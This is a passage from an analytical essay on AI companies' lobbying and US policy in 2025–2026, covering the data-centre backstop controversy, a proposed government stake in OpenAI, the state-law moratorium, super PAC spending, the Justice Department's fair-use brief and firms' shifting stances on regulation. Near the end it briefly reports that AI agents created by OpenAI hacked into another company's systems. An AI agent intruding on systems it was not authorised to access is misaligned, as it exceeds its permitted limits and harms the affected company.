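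After people attacked the idea online, Friar said she had worded it clumsily and had meant that American industrial strength required "the private sector and government playing their part". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. The headline of *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI* gives his reason: "If One Fails, Others Will Take Its Place". Altman denied that OpenAI wanted guarantees for its data centres, but Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* places his denial after Sacks's statement. Because the government had already refused, the denial is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have accepted. On 7 November officials told reporters anonymously that the government was not considering the idea, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports.

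OpenAI had already asked the government in writing for financial help. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused the company of "privatizing profits and socializing losses", and her office lists the requests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. In an October letter it asked the government to extend a tax credit for semiconductors to the wider AI supply chain. Friar went further than that letter, because a guarantee makes the public liable if a data centre fails, while a tax credit only makes it cheaper to build. She may simply have chosen a bad word, but her remark fits the company's requests much better than her retraction does.

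Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that the alarm was misplaced because technology companies fail all the time and the industry has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail. This is persuasive about OpenAI's chatbot business, since its users could switch to Google's, but less so about the data-centre build-out, which depends on long leases and loans. If OpenAI failed, Google would have no duty to take over its leases at the rents the landlords expected.

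Eighteen days after his refusal, Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, read this in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* as "laying the groundwork for bailout". His reading goes beyond what Sacks wrote. The warning would work equally well as an argument against state AI laws, which the White House was trying to block that month. Still, the warning weakens Sacks's earlier refusal. If the economy depends on AI investment, an official who promises to let an AI company fail may not be able to keep that promise, and lenders can infer this.

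Between Sacks's two statements, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government was backing a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. The Nation (2026) treats the loan as part of a federal effort to underwrite the AI market. A single power plant is weak evidence for that, since it could sell its electricity elsewhere if AI demand fell. But the loan does show that the administration's objection was narrower than it sounded, since it would lend money for the electricity AI data centres use even though it would not guarantee the data centres themselves.

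The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) calculates that federal tax relief saved three companies $50 billion in 2025, leaving them more cash for data centres. The institute opposes the build-out, and the companies could spend the savings on anything. Even so, the amount is fifty times the nuclear loan, and it drew far less outcry than Friar's one remark.

### A stake for the government

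Altman had also proposed that OpenAI give the government shares, which would be close to the opposite of a bailout. He pitched the idea to the administration in 2025 as part of a plan for a national wealth fund, according to Asianet Newsable. Malik (2026) notes in *Trump's Government Wants A Piece Of Big AI* that the news outlet Notus reported the idea in early June 2026. Trump soon confirmed the talks and said the arrangement would make the American public a partner in AI's growth.

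A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation. A public wealth fund would hold the shares, and the government would pay nothing for them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Under the proposal, other American AI companies would hand over similar stakes, though it was unclear whether they were willing.

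There is a good case for a public shareholding. Warren complained that the public might bear the losses while investors kept the profits, and a shareholding would at least give the public some of the profits. But in return OpenAI hoped to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in" from the administration, as the *FT* (2026) put it. A government that owned $42.6 billion of OpenAI would lose money whenever its regulation reduced the company's value. It would also find a rescue easier to justify, because it would be protecting the public's investment. Stakes in every lab would reduce the temptation to favour OpenAI over its rivals, but they would give the government a reason to protect the whole industry.

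### Biden's order and the case against an alliance

A week before he left office, Joe Biden signed an executive order to lease Defense and Energy department sites for gigawatt-scale AI data centres. Lazzaro (2025) discussed the order alongside Stargate as part of the same rush to build. The government was therefore offering federal land before Altman thanked Trump, and before anyone could know what a donation to Trump's inauguration would achieve. Biden and Trump agreed on little else, but both wanted the data centres built in America. This seriously weakens the idea that the industry bought federal support for them by courting Trump.

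Biden and Trump attached different conditions, though. Biden paired the data centres with new clean power and kept his safety-testing order in force. Trump revoked the testing order and invited companies to generate their own electricity, which at Frontier and in New Mexico means burning gas. The companies already had federal support for building, but under Trump they got it with fewer obligations, which gave them the mix of help and freedom from rules that Herrman says they want.

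It is harder to tell how much the courtship contributed to this. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* points out that Trump barely mentioned AI during his campaign. He then made it a priority on his first full day in office, which suggests that someone persuaded him in between. But he had already told the YouTuber Logan Paul in 2024 that AI was going to happen and that America had to "take the lead over China", so he held that opinion before Altman and Son gave him a very large investment figure.

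The other half of the objection, that officials refused a backstop, has some force. They quickly and publicly turned down the most valuable thing OpenAI had mentioned, in the same year that its chief executive had stood beside the president. An industry that controlled the administration would not have been refused like that. But refusing was easy in November 2025, when lenders were still willing to finance data centres without a guarantee, and it would be much harder if OpenAI stopped paying its rent.

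## Lobbying and law: what the industry asked for and what it got

Several AI companies had sent the White House written requests six months before Herrman accused them of asking for everything, so readers can compare those requests with what the government later did.

### The letters of March 2025

The letters were comments on what became the AI Action Plan. Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the company's letter on 13 March. The letter opens by quoting Trump's executive order of 23 January, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" (OpenAI, 2025).

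OpenAI's main proposal was a narrow, voluntary federal framework that would override the more than 700 AI bills pending in the states, Fortune (2025) reported. Companies that joined would let the US AI Safety Institute review their models. In return, they would get protection from state rules on the security of advanced models, warnings about threats, and "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security work. Fortune saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in the request for contracts. The administration had already gutted the institute through mass firings, so its reviews might have provided little oversight.

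Google joined OpenAI in asking for looser copyright limits on AI training, and both wanted the government to put a right to train into law, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. Its first item promised that the industry would be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", as quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The administration accepted OpenAI's complaint about state laws but not its proposed remedy. Instead, it proposed to steer federal AI money away from "states with burdensome AI regulations", a phrase the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites as a sign of the administration's priorities. Losing a grant would put pressure on a state but would not stop it from enforcing its law.

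The administration left copyright out of the plan, but Trump raised it at the launch, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. Officials had also heard from the industry's opponents on copyright. Before Trump spoke, the Association of American Publishers had welcomed parts of the plan, and its president, Maria Pallante, said the association had engaged with officials while they drafted it, according to Publishers Weekly (2025).

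On deregulation, at least, the companies were partly asking the administration to do what it had already announced. Trump had signed his January order seven weeks before OpenAI quoted it in its letter, so the companies' letters were probably not the only reason for the plan's friendly tone.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that included the state-law moratorium. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the moratorium would have bound cities and counties as well as states, and covered any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. On that reading, general laws against fraud or discrimination would still have applied to AI. The Institute for Law & AI describes the moratorium as a ban on enforcing virtually any AI rule, but acknowledges some debate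 about its exact scope.

That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it in a New York Times article the same month. He called a ten-year moratorium far too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and asked for a federal rule requiring the leading developers to disclose how they test for dangers. He was open to preemption, and wrote that such a federal standard could later supersede state laws.

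In the Senate, Ted Cruz took charge of the proposal. Budget bills can pass there with a simple majority, but only if their provisions concern federal spending or revenue, so Cruz's team rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. The Center for American Progress blames the moratorium's failure on this awkward workaround and on vague wording that gave it a wider reach than Cruz publicly claimed. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) gives more credit to Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to defeat it.

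On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz must have voted to strip his own proposal once it was clearly going to lose. Still, the largest technology companies had failed to get something they badly wanted from a Republican Congress. The two senators Altman had given money to before the 2024 election were Cruz, who championed the moratorium, and Blackburn, who defeated it.

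Congressional Republicans tried again on 20 November, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress can hardly refuse to pass. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the Republicans had not published the text. This attempt failed too. Meanwhile, someone leaked a draft executive order that would create a federal task force to sue states over their AI laws and let the government withhold broadband funds. An opinion article from the National Education Policy Center attacked the draft as part of an industry campaign to delay regulation. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that kept both measures.

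An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress has passed few AI statutes for a state law to conflict with, and the moratorium would have been one. Without it, the companies got a government willing to sue on their behalf. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a cautious state legislature, but it gives developers no immunity from state law.

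One likely target was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that autumn after years of lobbying. The law requires transparency from developers of the most advanced models and is meant to prevent catastrophic risk, which it defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York followed with a similar law.

Vice President JD Vance defended preemption as a way to stop "progressive" states from controlling the future of AI. That explanation fits California better than Texas and West Virginia, which also passed AI laws in 2025. A company operating nationwide can more reasonably complain that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow and that the strictest state may end up setting policy for the rest. The National Education Policy Center article responds that Texas and Ohio took Standard Oil to court, and Midwestern states regulated railroad rates,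 before federal antitrust law had any force. This history supports letting states act first, but it also supports an eventual national law, since the trusts operated across state lines as AI companies do.

### Spending on the midterms

In August 2025, the month after the Senate vote, supporters of lighter regulation set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It had raised more than $50 million by the end of the year, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Its funders include Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. It said it would support candidates of both parties, but in Texas it had backed only Republicans by mid-March. Its Texas affiliate accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending on the state's congressional races.

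The rest came from groups aligned with Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger safeguards. The New York Times, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, called the contest effectively a proxy war between OpenAI, which is aligned with Leading the Future, and Anthropic, an ally of Public First. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, according to an OpenSecrets count reported by WYSU (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future was holding another $31 million for the autumn.

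Much of the money went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator, and Public First supported him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had an unfriendly message for both companies. If the two spending counts are comparable, this primary accounted for more than half of the national total.

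In other races, both sides had strong records. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Since the two groups want opposite things, they cannot both have persuaded the voters, and they had probably picked candidates who were going to win anyway. Backing likely winners would still make sense if the aim was a grateful Congress. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had spent $200 million on friendly candidates in both parties in the 2024 elections, and the article on Lieu's website credits it with a major bill.

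Money did not make the industry popular. After the November elections, Politico credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" with uniting against AI companies and their data centres. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) agreed but objected to Politico calling them "doomers". He reserves the word for technologists who warn that AI could doom humanity and conclude that they should control it.

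### The government's brief on fair use

The administration later went further on copyright than it had in the Action Plan. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the combined lawsuits that the New York Times and other copyright owners brought against OpenAI. Federal law lets the department do this without the court's permission in any case that touches the government's interests, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. It was apparently the first time the government had intervened in a case about AI training.

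The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) begins with the national interest in a strong AI industry and cites the same January 2025 order that OpenAI had quoted. On national security, the department's lawyers argue to the court that a ruling against fair use would give foreign rivals an advantage. Herrman had described lobbyists making this argument a year earlier.

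Their legal argument was that training is highly transformative because developers copy works for a model to learn from. They also called the theory of market dilution deeply flawed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks the lawsuits. Under that theory, AI can harm the market for human work by flooding it with competing material. An author may be able to show that machine-written books are taking her readers even if none of them copies a passage from her work.

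The government had been less sure in May 2025, when the Copyright Office, under its director, Shira Perlmutter, took dilution seriously in a report on AI training. Trump dismissed Perlmutter the day after the report appeared. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler discusses the report as background to the new filing.

The filing supports part of Herrman's account of what OpenAI wanted. The government has now taken the company's side on training. But the Sora opt-out plan that Herrman criticised concerned the videos users could make. The department addressed only "the training stage", and it reached its conclusion by separating training from any infringing outputs, as the law professor Matthew Sag points out. Its argument would not stop a studio from suing over a copied character.

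OpenAI had also asked for a legal right to train, but the Justice Department's brief is only advisory, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes. The judge, Sidney Stein, can disagree with it, and so can the judges in other cases, of which Butterick counted 142 in September. The government's position is also not necessarily a favour to the company, because a federal judge had ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use. The department joined one side of a real legal dispute, though its emphasis on national dominance suggests that it cared about more than the correct reading of the statute.

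### Do the companies want no regulation?

AI companies asked for less regulation in their letters of 2025, but their leaders had earlier supported government involvement. In May 2023 leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about the risk of extinction, and Altman told Congress that he wanted to work with the government to prevent disaster. CTech's *AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations* contrasts those appeals with the requests of 2025, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls such promises "fickle". One explanation is that the companies offer to help write rules when they expect them and oppose rules when they think they can avoid them.

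The administration changed its position in 2026. In February 2025, Vance had told a Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and had suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in spring 2026, the White House considered requiring government tests and approval before a company could release a model. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said that models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Such a requirement would have been far stricter than anything in the state laws the White House was attacking. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, observed "a minor panic" in parts of the industry.

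The administration outlined a milder, voluntary vetting framework in an executive order of 2 June, but in practice it acted more harshly. The Next Web (2026) reported that in late June it was still blocking Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and had not explained why. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework" and wanted Washington to codify it. *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) gives the libertarian magazine Reason's opinion of where this was heading.

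A company that dislikes regulation may still prefer a written rule to an official who can stop a product without giving reasons, so Lekas's request does not prove a change of mind about regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed voluntary vetting in exchange for relief from state laws. The companies now faced the vetting, but Congress had still not given them the relief.

The calls of September 2026 are harder to explain as a wish for predictability. On 12 September Amodei published a long essay arguing for slower development of powerful AI. The public already had reasons to worry. In July, AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems, and in September a former Anthropic employee said the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) lists these events but tells readers not to take the executives' warnings at face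 value. He thinks Altman and Amodei talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger someone else should prevent, which distracts from what their companies are doing.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is equally critical but accepts that people inside the labs believe their warnings. He adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. Amodei's record supports Karpf's concession, because Amodei took two positions that were not obvious ways to please the president. He opposed the moratorium in 2025, when it would have freed his own company from state rules, and he asked for a slowdown while Trump, in Talking Points Memo's summary (2026), was describing criticism of AI as a shadowy plot.

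Sincere people can still write rules that suit themselves. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) considers such self-serving rules a more immediate danger than AI itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to deny that regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

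On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluators who test models would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

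Vance and Sacks suspect that large companies want burdensome rules that small rivals cannot afford. The leaked bill is poor evidence for that, because a start-up could easily meet such light requirements. The bill fits better with a different form of self-interest, in which a company accepts modest federal oversight in exchange for protection from stricter state laws. OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange in March 2025. This is also closer to Herrman's description, since the same statute would give the company an exemption and a legal protection.

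Anthropic could answer that a weak law is better than none, and that a stronger one had little chance while Trump was dismissing the danger. That would justify the high bar for blocking a model. It does not explain why states should have to give up laws they have already passed, unless other companies made overriding those laws a condition of their support.

The phrase "the industry" can hide disagreements between AI companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for the moratorium that Amodei opposed, and donors on the two sides paid for rival campaigns. But the disagreement is narrower than the campaign spending suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been willing to accept some federal oversight, and both have proposed that federal law override at least some state law. In June 2026 Anthropic's allies were spending heavily to elect the sponsor of New York's AI safety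 law, and by October the company was circulating a bill that would override some state rules.
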